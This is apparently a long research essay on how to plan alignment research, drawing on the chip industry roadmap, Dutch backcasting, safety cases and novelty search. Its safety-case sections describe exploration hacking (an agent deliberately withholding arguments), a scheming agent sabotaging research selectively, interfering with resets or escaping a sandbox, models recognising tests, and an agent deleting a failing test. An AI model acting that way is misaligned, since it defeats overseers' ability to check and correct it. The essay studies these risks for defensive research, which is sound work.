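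AI companies have fewer suppliers than chipmakers do. They develop most of their safety methods themselves and can often change a monitor in weeks. A roadmap's published dates would matter more to outside evaluators, who have to hire and train people, and to anyone building secure data centres or designing security features into chips. Those jobs take years, so a team that waits until the need is obvious will finish too late.

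### The Singapore Consensus and later agendas

A meeting in Singapore in April 2025 was the closest equivalent to a founding workshop for an alignment roadmap. More than 100 people from 11 countries attended, including researchers from rival American AI companies and from Chinese universities. In May they published the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, which divides the field into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release.

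The Singapore Consensus is strongest on sharing between competitors. It identifies areas of mutual interest, such as methods of evaluating risk, where competitors would lose little by working together, much as rival aircraft makers exchange safety information. The agreement of American and Chinese researchers on this was an achievement, since the chip roadmap began as a purely American response to Japan and took six years to include foreign competitors.

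It meets the other conditions much less well. The participants called for more precise and repeatable measurements of AI risk, but did not choose a measure for the field to adopt. Unlike the chip makers' table, it gives no dates or performance targets, so a supplier could learn from it which problems matter but not how good a solution has to be or when it is needed.

Two months later, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and colleagues from several competing companies and research groups took on a narrower problem, how to catch misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning. They argued that this method is valuable but fragile, and asked developers to measure how well it works for each model and publish the results. Such a measurement is much closer to one row of a roadmap, because different companies could report the same quantity for every new model. But newer models' reasoning is becoming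 harder to monitor, and safety researchers want to stop that trend. Chip makers earned more by staying on their trend, whereas an AI company might have to give up some performance to keep its models' reasoning readable.

DARPA's AI Forge list has the customers that a roadmap needs, because AI companies and government agencies helped choose its challenges. But the list mainly guides short awards, whereas equipment makers valued the chip roadmap because they could use it to decide what to start on for customers who would need it five or ten years later.

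### A roadmap made only of red cells

A full alignment roadmap written today would consist mostly of targets with no known solution, but it could still be useful. In 1999 the chip roadmap warned that unsolved problems could block progress by 2005, and the 2001 edition warned that this could happen as early as 2003. The warnings helped direct money and researchers to those problems, including gate insulation.

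Even a red cell in the chip roadmap contained a number. Engineers knew how thin the insulation had to be and how much current could leak through it, and lacked only a material that met both requirements. For many alignment problems, researchers can't yet specify a number. They can't state, for example, how much evidence about a model's aims would be enough to trust it with important decisions. It would be more honest to leave such a cell blank than to colour it red, and researchers would need to work out how to measure the problem before anyone sets a date for solving it.

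The chip makers' roadmap had white and yellow cells as well as red ones, so a supplier could earn money from this year's needs while working on a harder problem for later. If every cell were red, nobody could tell which problems to attempt first, and a date would be little more than a guess. Experts kept publishing such guesses for low-κ insulation, and repeatedly had to push the dates back. An alignment roadmap should therefore print each earlier forecast beside the new one, so that funders can see which targets keep slipping.

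### How a roadmap can narrow research

The chip roadmap's organisers tried to leave room for new ideas by listing needs instead of solutions. Khan finds that the roadmap narrowed research anyway. Academic researchers cited the problems it listed in their grant applications, and the industry's main funder of university research reorganised its programme to match the roadmap's chapters. This drew universities towards the companies' most urgent problems, just as the companies were cutting back their own long-term research.

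In a section called "Needs Not Addressed", the 1994 edition encouraged work on completely new devices and warned that the industry was not doing enough to understand the limits of existing ones. The next edition, in 1997, barely mentioned the subject. A chapter on new devices appeared in 2001, but nobody had found a successor to the silicon transistor by the time Khan finished his study in 2017. There may be no good successor, or researchers may have started looking too late.

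The same thing could easily happen in alignment. A table with rows for monitors and sandboxes would attract people to those topics, because they could show a funder which cell they were working on. Leo Gao's attempt to understand networks thoroughly would have no obvious row, and neither would methods nobody has thought of yet. Wentworth worries about the streetlight effect, in which researchers choose problems because they are tractable, and a roadmap like this would have the whole field agree on which problems to choose.

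An alignment roadmap would cost little to try. The US chip roadmap cost about $1 million a year, roughly 1% of what the Institute for Progress estimates the world spends on technical research into AI misuse and misalignment. A first edition could cover only monitoring, sandboxes and data centre security, where engineers can already set numerical targets. Funders should set aside a separate budget for research the roadmap doesn't cover, and the people who maintain the roadmap should have no say in how that budget is spent.

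## Backcasting: Dutch sustainability planning and safety cases for future AI

The chip makers worked out what they needed by assuming that a trend would continue. Backcasting is for planners who want a trend to stop. It works back from a desired future and is a kind of backchaining for whole industries or countries.

*Backcasting for a sustainable future* (Quist, 2007) traces the method to the energy analyst Amory Lovins. In the 1970s, energy planners usually extrapolated from past growth in demand and concluded that their countries would need many more large fossil-fuel and nuclear plants. Lovins thought future demand depended mainly on current policy. He imagined a future society that used little energy and relied more on renewable sources, then asked which policies would lead there. John Robinson, who worked on energy policy in Canada, named this approach "energy backcasting" in 1982.

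Suppose electricity use has grown by 7% a year, doubling about every ten years. A forecaster tells the power company to double its capacity within a decade. A backcaster might start by imagining a country that uses no more electricity in 40 years than it does today. Most of its buildings would need good insulation by then, and because buildings last for decades, builders would need new rules within a few years. The forecast is wrong if demand stops growing, while the backcast, which makes no prediction, fails if nobody can find a believable route to the future it describes.

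Robinson's 1990 version has six steps.

1. Decide what the study is for.
2. Set goals, limits and targets for the future.
3. Describe the present system, including the materials that flow through it.
4. State the outside conditions that planners cannot control, such as population growth.
5. Build scenarios that meet the goals.
6. Work out the scenarios' social, economic and environmental effects, and revise any that are physically impossible or do too much harm.

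Robinson intended the result as a way to compare how feasible different futures were and what each would involve, not as a blueprint. He also noted that planners can work back from a future they want to avoid, as alignment researchers do when they start from a disaster.

In 1996 the Swedish researcher Karl Dreborg wrote that backcasting is worth using when a problem is complex and persistent and solving it requires major change. Existing trends should also be part of the problem, markets should be failing to deal with the harm, and there should be enough time to develop radical alternatives. The Swedish researchers Höjer and Mattsson proposed checking the forecasts first and using backcasting only if present trends seemed unlikely to reach the goal.

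### From a vision of dinner to a research agenda

In the early 1990s, staff at the Dutch environment ministry asked how much cleaner technology would have to become over the next 50 years. They used a standard formula:

environmental impact = population × wealth per person × impact per unit of wealth

For example, suppose the population doubles, wealth per person grows fivefold and the total impact has to halve. Then 0.5 = 2 × 5 × T, so T, the impact per unit of wealth, must fall to a twentieth of its present level. The ministry's assumptions gave a reduction factor of about 10 to 30, and it adopted "factor 20" partly as a symbol. Existing policies could achieve a factor of two to five.

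Five ministries therefore backed the Sustainable Technology Development programme, which began in 1993 with a small office outside government. It ran 15 backcasting projects on subjects such as water, housing and food. The Swedish studies had mostly relied on experts, but the Dutch also brought in companies, officials and campaign groups so that somebody would act on the results.

One project concerned meat, whose production takes a lot of land and energy and had left the Netherlands with a serious manure problem. The programme proposed developing a meat-like product, possibly from animal tissue grown in a laboratory. Some members of the national agricultural research council firmly opposed research on "alternative protein sources". They accepted the topic after long discussions and a change of name to Novel Protein Foods.

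In the project's vision, by 2035 these foods would replace nearly 40% of the meat the Dutch ate, with a twentieth of the environmental burden. The team reasoned roughly as follows.

1. Experts expected processed products, such as sausages and mince, to grow from 45% to 75% of the meat market. They thought the new foods could replace half of these but no steaks, and 0.75 × 0.5 = 37.5%.
2. The new foods therefore had to work as ingredients in processed dishes and did not need to imitate a steak. Three kinds looked most promising: mince-like, fibrous and fermented.
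3. Consultants had listed 15 categories of protein source and technology. Researchers dropped laboratory-grown tissue early because it needed too much energy and was too immature. They narrowed the rest to 18 options and then to seven, with protein from sources such as peas, lupins and moulds.
4. Economists estimated what the seven would cost, environmental scientists compared them with pork, and other researchers studied what consumers wanted. The environmental burden came out 10 to 30 times lower than pork's, but food companies did not yet know enough to make the products.
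5. The team turned this missing knowledge into an agenda with seven groups of activities, including basic research, product development and better ways of growing the crops.

The project was less orderly than this list. The team worked out the detailed vision only after a lot of analysis, and Quist found it hard to tell afterwards which parts of the plan came from working backwards from the vision and which came from ordinary forward planning.

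### What remained after five to ten years

Quist interviewed participants and other experts in 2004 and 2005 to find out what had followed from three Dutch backcasting projects.

| Project | When it ran | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Novel protein foods | 1993–1996 | A university research programme, product development in companies and work by campaign groups |
| Farmland that also serves nature, recreation and water management | Between 1993 and 1997 | A large programme in the Winterswijk region and similar plans elsewhere |
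| Sustainable eating at home | 1998–2000 | Almost nothing, after funders rejected the follow-up proposals |

The protein project's main successor was Profetas, a programme of 15 doctoral and postdoctoral projects that ran from 1999 to 2004 and cost about 3 million guilders. It dropped the 40% target and studied only one crop, the green pea. Three of its five company partners left because of takeovers and changes of strategy. Another company developed an ingredient from mould protein but postponed its launch when a supermarket price war made meat very cheap.

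The vision also included an early milestone of replacing 5% of meat by 2005. Quist reports that consumption of meat alternatives was growing by 10–15% a year but their share was still below 5%, so the project seems to have missed the milestone. In all three cases, whatever survived was still small compared with the system it was supposed to change, and most of the money came from the government.

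In the two projects with lasting effects, influential people championed the vision, senior managers protected the work, and participants contributed money or substantial staff time. Both projects concentrated on a single vision and on what would happen afterwards. The household project had three visions and a more academic focus. Its participants had a lot of influence over the content, but this was not enough to make them act on the visions.

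This is useful evidence because hardly anyone returns to a planning exercise after so long, and Quist included a failure. But three cases are too few to show which of these conditions mattered. The household project also had only about five years to produce results, and its funder, the European Union, would not pay for follow-up work. Nobody compared the projects with similar ones that did not use backcasting. Some effects are also uncertain. In 2005 the dairy company Campina launched a meat substitute with a €3 million marketing campaign. Campina had attended a meeting of the protein project, but it bought the invention from an independent cook, and Quist could not confirm a connection with the project.

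The evaluators weren't independent either. Quist had worked on both food projects, and Philip Vergragt, one of the thesis supervisors, had helped write the proposal for the Dutch programme. Quist, Vergragt and the other supervisor, Wil Thissen, returned to the subject in a 2011 journal article, *The impact and spin-off of participatory backcasting*.

### An argument written before the system exists

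Engineers in dangerous industries write safety cases to argue, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. For example, the designers of a new American nuclear reactor must show that the expected rate of damage to its core is below 1 in 10,000 per year. Writing a safety case is a form of backcasting when researchers do it before they have the system or the evidence. They set out the argument they want to make eventually, then look for what it lacks.

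*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, does this for debate, a training method in which two AI systems argue in front of a judge. Training rewards the winner, in the hope that honest debaters will win because their opponents will expose false arguments. The debaters can keep narrowing the dispute, so the judge has to settle only a small final point.

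In the sketch, an AI company uses a slightly superhuman agent for research. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection, on a task that would take people one or two weeks. It then sends back a paper, and the company resets the data centre. The main danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for instance by faking results. To show that the agent won't do this, the company has to defend four claims.

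1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as possible.
2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers only a small fraction of the time.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate low while the company uses the agent.
4. An agent that makes so few errors cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

To support the first claim, the company can show that further training no longer improves the agent's results. But the agent may be holding back. If it knows a strong counterargument that it does not want people to learn about, it may never use it. The judge then never rewards the agent for using it, and the training record looks the same as if the agent had run out of good arguments. Researchers call this exploration hacking. The company needs evidence that it isn't happening, and nobody knows how to get that evidence reliably.

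Buhl and colleagues leave two evidence boxes blank. One is for evidence that exploration hacking is the main way the first claim could fail, a view they call mostly a hunch. The other is for evidence that small changes in the debaters' probability estimates would not change the outcome of a whole debate.

The fourth claim depends on a calculation. Suppose a run consists of 1,000 actions, 0.1% of actions are bad, and sabotage takes ten bad actions. A run then has one bad action on average. If errors are independent, the chance of ten or more in a run is about one in nine million. But a scheming agent could behave perfectly for nine runs and take ten bad actions in the tenth. Its average error rate would still be 0.1%, but it would sabotage one run in ten. The resets and continued training should make this harder, although Buhl and colleagues accept that an agent might interfere with the resets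 or coordinate across runs.

They conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques, but writing it gave them new research ideas, which became the basis of the alignment section of the institute's research agenda. One idea is to train small models to hold back deliberately and test whether any method can detect it. The sketch produced a list of research problems, as the Dutch protein project did.

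*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects that alignment researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without enough of the practice. Safety engineers use safety cases throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, whereas AI researchers have mostly presented them as justifications for releasing a finished system. This criticism only partly applies to the debate sketch, which affects how a company would train the agent and build the data centre. But a hazard analysis would have started with the threats, while the sketch starts with a favoured technique and works through only one of its three threats in detail, leaving out malicious code and the agent's escape.

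### Guiding basic research and individual projects

Other researchers have proposed safety-case-inspired basic research, in which the practical need in Stokes's scheme is a future safety case. They point out that nuclear engineers can estimate the risk of an accident because physicists understand reactors, while AI researchers have no comparable theory of neural networks. They want theorists, engineers and regulators to work on the same safety case even if they have different backgrounds. Physicists and radio engineers worked together this way on wartime transmitters. The engineers used the physicists' theory to improve their circuits, and their way of thinking about inputs and outputs later influenced physics.

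This could help theorists who have never worked on AI safety, since a mathematician could study how to detect exploration hacking without first deciding what matters most in the field. But the proposal leaves the details of the safety case for later, and without them a researcher can say that almost any theory of neural networks might contribute to it. Researchers would do better to ask which missing evidence their theory could supply.

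The advice to write an unreasonably specific story applies similar reasoning to one person's work. For example, a researcher who wants to make AI monitoring cheaper would see that her story depends on companies adopting her monitor, so she needs to join one of them or get its attention.

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, used the word "nearcasting" for answering strategic questions about transformative AI on the assumption that it arrives in a world much like today's. He imagined a company called Magma that expected to build such a system within a year using existing training methods, and asked what it should do to keep the system under control. The assumption lets researchers discuss particular training methods and safeguards instead of unknown ones, but nearcasts go out of date quickly. Models that reason at length before answering soon gave developers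 a new way to monitor AI, and that method is now becoming less reliable, so a plan written in 2022 would already have needed at least two revisions.

### Whether backcasting suits alignment

Alignment meets most of Dreborg's conditions. It is a complex and persistent problem, the trend towards more capable systems is part of the problem, and companies do not bear all the harm they might cause. But alignment does not meet the condition about time. The Dutch planned 40 or 50 years ahead, while many alignment researchers expect dangerous systems within a few years. That leaves little time for a radical alternative that needs decades of development.

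The Dutch participants could also describe what they wanted, because they had eaten mince and could measure the environmental burden of pork on existing farms. Nobody has seen the agent in the debate sketch, so Buhl and colleagues assume that it is only slightly superhuman and too limited to manipulate its own training. The argument does not cover a more capable system. They also say that the third and fourth claims fail when a few mistakes could do great harm, which will probably be the case for the most dangerous systems. The sketch is therefore most useful for an intermediate stage, in which companies use carefully confined AI to help with alignment research.

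Partial success is worth less in a safety case than in sustainability planning. If novel protein foods had replaced 10% of meat instead of 40%, the Netherlands would still have had about a quarter of the benefit, but a safety case with three sound claims and one false one may give no assurance.

Changing the goal is also more dangerous in a safety case than in sustainability planning. Quist found that the protein vision survived partly because people adapted it. The environment ministry turned it into support for vegetarian products already on sale, while the Profetas researchers extended it to the world's protein supply. These changes brought in new participants and did little harm. A company that similarly replaced a safety claim it could not prove with one it could might keep everyone's support but end up with an unsafe system.

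### How long plans fail

A plan in which every step is necessary succeeds with probability

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where each p is the chance that a step succeeds if the earlier ones have. The result falls quickly as the plan gets longer.

| Necessary steps | Each step has a 90% chance | Each step has an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 80% |
| 5 | 59% | 33% |
| 10 | 35% | 11% |
| 20 | 12% | 1% |

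Branching can greatly improve a plan's chance of success, but how much depends on where the branches are. In the ten-step plan, each step has an 80% chance of success. If a second team follows a separate ten-step plan with the same odds, the chance that at least one team succeeds is only about 20%. If the planners instead have two independent ways to complete each step, each step has a 96% chance and the whole plan about 66%. This works better because a failed method at one step doesn't waste the work on the other nine. It is possible only if both methods for a step lead to the same next step.

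Revising the plan has a similar effect. Suppose the planners have no alternatives ready, but they notice and replace half of the steps that fail. Each step then has a 90% chance of success, and the plan's chance rises from 11% to 35%. This depends on learning about failures while there is still time and money to respond.

These figures assume that the alternatives fail independently, which is often untrue. Buhl and colleagues list six ideas for showing that an agent is not holding back. If each had an independent 30% chance of working, the chance of at least one working would be about 88%. But Buhl and colleagues strongly expect that any solution will need new techniques for looking inside the network. If those techniques never arrive, most of the six ideas could fail together, and the real chance could be much closer to 30%.

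A chance of success that would be excellent for a research plan can be far too low for a safety case. If a company is 95% sure of each of the four claims, assuming the earlier ones hold, it can be only about 81% sure that all four are true. The agent may be harmless even if the argument fails, but few people would accept those odds for a system that could cause a catastrophe. Buhl and colleagues suggest combining separate arguments, such as one based on debate and one based on studying the model's internal workings. If two arguments each had a 19% chance of being wrong, for unrelated reasons, the chance that both were wrong would be less than 4%.

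Researchers working from a safety case should therefore begin with a doubtful claim that they can test with little effort, even if it comes late in the argument. In the debate sketch, they could train small models to hold back and check whether any method detects it before spending years on better debate rules. If every method fails, they will know early that they need a different argument.

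## Does goal-directed planning need a well-specified target?

A safety case can guide research because somebody has written down what the finished argument must show. One objection to goal-directed planning is that nobody can write this down for alignment as a whole.

1. To plan backwards from a goal, people need a target specification, meaning a statement of the goal precise enough that they could tell whether they had reached it.
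2. Alignment researchers have no agreed test of whether an AI system is aligned.
3. Backward planning in alignment will therefore either get stuck or aim at a stand-in that is easier to measure. Researchers who reach the stand-in may then believe they have solved the real problem.

If this argument is right, alignment researchers should mostly explore. It is a serious argument against a single plan for the whole field, but a much weaker one against plans for particular problems.

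### Three rules for technological fixes

In *The Moon and the Ghetto* (1977), Nelson argued that efforts to fix American slums failed partly because people disagreed about what the problem was. Economists, engineers and policy experts each described it in their own terms and rejected the others' descriptions, so they argued about facts and values at the same time. In *The Moon and the Ghetto revisited* (2011), Nelson contrasted medicine, which can now prevent or cure many once-fatal diseases, with schooling, where teaching methods have made little progress.

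Nelson and Daniel Sarewitz, who studies science policy at Arizona State University, had already based three rules on this contrast in a 2008 Nature article. ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* summarises the rules.

According to one rule, the technology must contain most of the cause and effect that connects the problem to its solution. A vaccine acts on nearly everything that matters for preventing a disease, so it works even in a badly run health system. A good sandbox comes close to meeting this rule, because an agent with no route to the internet can't attack a hospital's computers, however careless its users are. Training a model on human ratings doesn't come close, because the ratings change what the model says to raters, and developers hope that this also changes what it does when nobody can check.

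Another rule is that people must be able to judge the effects by fairly uncontroversial criteria. Vaccines have always had opponents, but their effectiveness is hard to argue against, so doctors, schools, insurers and manufacturers can coordinate their work. People can also agree on whether an agent has escaped from a sandbox, but agreeing on a model's aims is harder, because a model that passes every test may have done so only by recognising the tests.

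The remaining rule is that research helps most when it improves a standardised technique that already works. The first vaccine came from trial and error guided by folk wisdom, and researchers have been improving on it for more than two centuries. Training on feedback, which most AI companies use and keep refining, may be the equivalent in alignment. But OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments suggested that such training would work poorly once models are much more capable than the people rating their outputs.

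Each rule therefore holds for some narrow problems in alignment, but none holds for alignment as a whole. When a problem doesn't meet the rules, Sarewitz recommends describing the research as a search for fundamental knowledge that can succeed only in the long term, with "a significant chance of failure". That fairly describes research on models' aims, and it is very different from OpenAI's promise to solve the core problems in four years.

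In *A formal discussion of the Sarewitz-Nelson rules*, Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz argue that the rules are neither necessary nor sufficient for progress. Alessandro Volta invented the electric battery with no supporting theory and no standard technique to improve, and his first results came by chance. Almudi and colleagues would use the rules to exclude unpromising routes, then have researchers pursue several of the others in parallel. Experts would score a technology from 0 to 1 on each rule, and a zero on any rule would make the total zero. But a funder who applied this strictly might have rejected Volta's battery. A low score is a better reason to lower expectations and reduce spending than to refuse funding altogether.

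### Progress through reliable feedback

The rules build on Nelson's (2002) argument in *On the Uneven Evolution of Human Know-How* that practical knowledge grows fastest where people can try a well-defined change, get a clear result and repeat it elsewhere. People learned that limes prevent scurvy long before anyone knew about vitamins, because lime juice is easy to prescribe and scurvy is easy to recognise. But a teaching method that works in one school often fails in the next. Teachers can't fully describe what they did, classes differ, and the effects may take years to appear.

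The people who dealt with scurvy needed a test for one disease and a repeatable treatment, but not a definition of good health. This suggests the objection's first premise is too strong. Planners need reliable feedback on the next step, but can often manage with a vaguer idea of the final goal.

Alignment researchers have one advantage over teachers because anyone with a copy of a model can repeat an experiment on it almost exactly. However, Nelson adds that laboratory tests help only if they predict results in use. Aircraft designers could rely on wind tunnels because air flows over a small-scale wing much as it flows over a real one, but nobody can yet rely on tests of a language model in the same way.

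Sometimes people can change a technology to make it easier to study. Factories did this when they replaced workers' individual methods with standard steps and machines. Nelson doubted that schools should go far in this direction, because people value the differences between children. AI developers have fewer reasons to avoid it. They could train models to have simpler networks or more readable reasoning, although the models might perform worse.

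### When aiming at the goal makes it harder to reach

Even a perfectly specified goal can mislead a search. Lehman and Stanley (2011) showed this in *Abandoning Objectives* with simulated robots that had to find their way through a maze.

A small neural network controlled each robot, using sensors for nearby walls and for the direction of the exit. An evolutionary algorithm tested many networks, kept the ones with the highest scores and made altered copies of them. In the goal-directed version, a robot scored well if it finished close to the exit. In the other version, called novelty search, the exit did not affect the score at all. A robot scored well if it finished far from where other robots had finished:

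novelty = average distance to the k nearest finishing points of other robots

Lehman and Stanley kept everything else the same and also tried choosing robots at random. The mazes had dead ends that led towards the exit.

| Maze | Novelty search | Goal-directed search | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | Solved in all 40 runs, after 18,274 trials on average | Solved in all 40 runs, after 56,334 trials on average | Solved in 21 of 40 runs |
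| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | Not tested |

In the hard maze, the route to the exit first led away from it. Goal-directed search kept favouring robots that had stopped in dead ends near the exit, so it did no better than chance. Novelty search stopped rewarding a dead end once several robots had finished there. It also taught a simulated two-legged robot to walk farther, an average of 4.0 metres compared with 2.9 for goal-directed search.

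*Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* concludes that, in general, the more ambitious an objective is, the less useful its measure of progress is for choosing a direction. On this view, alignment researchers might do better to pursue whatever is new without asking whether it brings them closer to safe AI.

But mazes differ from research. Novelty search needed about 35,000 trials on average to solve the hard maze, far more than most research teams could run. When two of the maze's walls were removed, robots could always reach somewhere new by wandering around outside, and novelty search did not do significantly better than goal-directed search. Research is more like this open maze, because there is no limit to the number of new facts to collect about neural networks.

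The experimenters also had to decide what counted as new, and they chose finishing positions because they knew location mattered. When they instead counted robots as different only if they finished at different distances from the exit, novelty search solved the hard maze in just 11 of 40 runs. A funder who wanted novel research would have to make a similar choice, and would need some idea of the goal to choose well.

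Most importantly, none of the robots planned backwards. The goal-directed search only rewarded closeness to the exit, whereas a person with a map could trace the route back from the exit and avoid the dead ends. The experiment is therefore good evidence against trusting a misleading measure of progress, but it provides little evidence about whether backchaining works when planners know something about the route.

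Novelty search still needs a test for success, too. The experimenters had to check whether each robot had reached the exit to know when to stop. Lehman and Stanley explicitly deny that novelty search is "better", and suggest using it to find rough solutions that a goal-directed search can refine.

### Rival targets for alignment

The objection's second premise is correct in that researchers have proposed several targets and agreed on none of them.

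| Target | What would count as reaching it | What researchers can't yet do |
|---|---|---|
| The system does what its user or developer intends | It acts as they would want, even where they can't check | Distinguish good aims from good behaviour in tests |
| The system pursues a formal goal fixed in advance | It pursues a mathematical goal that leads to outcomes people want | Show that the goal is right, or build a system that pursues it |
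| The system avoids every failure on a list | Each failure is rarer than a stated limit | Complete the list, or rule out that the system recognises the tests |

If a programmer asks an AI agent to make her software pass a failing test and the agent deletes the test, almost everyone would agree that it hasn't done what she intended. It is harder to judge an agent that fixes the software by rewriting a part she wanted to keep, or one whose developer forbids what she asked for. Even when an agent does exactly what she wants, people can't deduce its motives from its behaviour, which Ngo considers the core of the alignment problem.

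Ngo also thinks it makes more sense to call a system aligned than to call a piece of research alignment research, because it is hard to predict what a discovery will lead to and researchers disagree about which effects would be good. He therefore recommends two criteria that researchers can use without agreeing on a target. Research should focus on a system's worst behaviour instead of its average behaviour, and it should explain what happens inside the network as well as describing the outputs.

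A commenter preferred to define alignment research by what the researcher is trying to achieve. Ngo replied that grants would then go to people who expressed the right opinions. He is right that motives are a poor basis for funding, but his own criteria can also include work that doesn't make any system safer. He accepts that "trying to scientifically understand deep learning" is too broad, because much of that work would mainly help people train more capable models.

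Orthogonal, a small research organisation, takes backchaining further than almost anyone else in the field. It wants to write an AI system's goal entirely in mathematics and then design a new kind of system to pursue it. It reasons that a system's concepts may change as it learns, which could change any goal that refers to them, whereas a mathematical goal would stay the same. The goal would have to lead to desirable actions when an imaginary computer with unlimited power pursues it, and a real system would then need to pursue it well enough with limited power.

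This would make the target precise but not necessarily correct. Nobody can run the imaginary computer, so people would have to judge the goal by reasoning about it. If they missed a mistake, a powerful system would pursue the mistaken goal very effectively, which is the most dangerous form of aiming at a stand-in. Orthogonal doesn't expect its plan to work in most possible futures, or perhaps even in a tenth of them.

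A list of failures is less ambitious and easier to agree on. People with different ideas of a good AI system can agree that it shouldn't fake research results or copy itself out of a data centre. Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that most AI research shows what a system can do, while alignment research has to "prove the negative" and show that certain things won't happen. Regulators already ask for this kind of evidence from makers of aircraft and medical devices, who must show that specific failures are rare enough.

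Proving a negative takes a lot of evidence. If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that

failure rate < about 3 / n

If a system passes 3,000 tests without a failure, that supports a claim that its failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, but showing a rate below one in a million takes about 3 million tests. The tests must also resemble real use, and the system must behave the same way in both. Navaie warns that an advanced model may hide unsafe behaviour during testing, and that no finite set of tests can cover everything people might ask a general-purpose system to do. Aviation aims for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, but Navaie doesn't propose a similar target for alignment, because AI systems lack the stable conditions and well-defined failures that make such a target meaningful.

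Navaie instead wants researchers to document safety claims so that outsiders can check them. In a pilot sample of 10 alignment papers, none cited an independent check of its main claim. The sample is tiny and only one person assessed it, but the result suggests that researchers could improve their evidence a lot without first agreeing on a definition of alignment.

### Working with an incomplete target

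Partial tests can guide research even if nobody can test the final goal. For example, chemical engineers try out a new process in a pilot plant before they build a factory. So backward planning doesn't have to get stuck, but stand-ins for the goal can still mislead it. Distance from the exit was also a partial test, and it led the robots into dead ends.

Researchers can reduce this danger by keeping a second test that nobody uses to train or select models. Suppose a team improves its lie detector from 60% to 90% on the main test, but only from 58% to 61% on the second. Most of the improvement is specific to the main test, and the team should find out why before going further. DeepMind's interpretability team recommends similar checks on its proxy tasks. The second test helps only if it is closer to the real problem, or at least has different flaws.

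Specifications also tend to improve during research. Nelson describes techniques and understanding as developing together, and in *The Moon and the Ghetto* he recommends tackling hard problems through a series of experiments. Researchers working on lie detectors, for instance, have had to separate deliberate lies from sincere mistakes, which gives later teams a more precise target.

However, specifications don't always improve fast enough, or at all. In 2002 Nelson cited breast cancer, where after many years of effort doctors still disputed which treatments worked. A team can also change its specification to suit the results it already has. If a model passes an honesty test by refusing to answer, the team has good reason to add a requirement that it answer. But dropping one kind of lie from the definition because a detector misses it only hides the problem. Teams should therefore record which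 cases the old specification got wrong, so that outsiders can judge whether the change was justified.

The best reply to the objection is that ruling out failures doesn't require a full definition of success. The HACMS teams, for example, ruled out certain memory errors in a quadcopter's software without defining what makes a good aircraft. However, an AI system that refuses every request would pass many safety tests, so a plan based on a list of failures also needs a minimum standard of usefulness. The list also covers only failures someone has thought of, and this limitation matters more for a new kind of AI system than for a quadcopter.

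These replies justify backward planning for a sandbox, a monitor or a defence against one known kind of deception, but not a promise to solve alignment by a set date, which would be more like promising to cure cancer than promising to land on the Moon.

### How sure of the target a planner needs to be

A simple model shows when a doubtful target is still worth pursuing. The numbers are only illustrative. Suppose directed work succeeds with a probability of 0.5 if its target is right and never succeeds if the target is wrong. Exploration succeeds with a probability of 0.15 either way. If q is the probability that the target is right, directed work is better when

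0.5 × q > 0.15, so q > 0.3

A planner can therefore have serious doubts about a target and still be right to pursue it. The planner may do better, though, by checking the target first. If the check is perfectly reliable, the team does directed work when the target is right and explores when it is wrong:

chance of success = 0.5 × q + 0.15 × (1 − q)

The last column of the table shows the largest share of the budget worth spending on the check, assuming the chance of success is proportional to the money left.

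| Chance the target is right | Directed work | Exploration | Check first | Largest share worth spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 15% | 18.5% | 19% |
| 30% | 15% | 15% | 25.5% | 41% |
| 50% | 25% | 15% | 32.5% | 23% |
| 80% | 40% | 15% | 43% | 7% |

The check helps most when the planner can't decide between the two approaches. A real check would sometimes be wrong. One that is right 80% of the time and uses no resources raises the chance of success from 15% to about 21% when q is 30%. When q is 80%, the same check doesn't help, because even after a bad result the target would still have a 50% chance of being right, and the planner should do the directed work anyway.

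A first stage is more valuable if it can repair a bad target as well as detect one. Suppose the check is again perfectly reliable, and researchers replace half of the wrong targets with right ones. When q is 30%, the chance of success then rises to about 38%, two and a half times what either approach would achieve without the first stage.

The break-even point also depends on what happens when the target is wrong. The American search for human cancer viruses had a largely mistaken premise but still contributed to the discovery of cancer genes. If directed work has a 5% chance of such a success with the wrong target, it is the better choice when q is above about 22%. In alignment, though, a wrong target could lead a company to release a dangerous system. If that harm equals a tenth of the value of success, the break-even point rises to about 42%.

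A funder with several teams should often support both approaches, even when one is clearly better for a single team. Suppose there are four teams, q is 50%, all directed teams share one target, and the teams' results are otherwise independent. Four directed teams then have a 47% chance of at least one success, and four exploring teams have a 48% chance. Two of each have a 55% chance, because the exploring teams can still succeed if the shared target is wrong.

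For an alignment target, the first stage could be a contest. Before paying for years of work towards a proposed test of honesty, a funder could give several outside teams six weeks to train models that pass the test while deceiving users. If the teams succeed easily, the funder can use their models to learn what the test fails to measure and try to repair it. If they all fail, the funder has more reason to trust the test as a target, provided the teams were skilled enough to have found a flaw.
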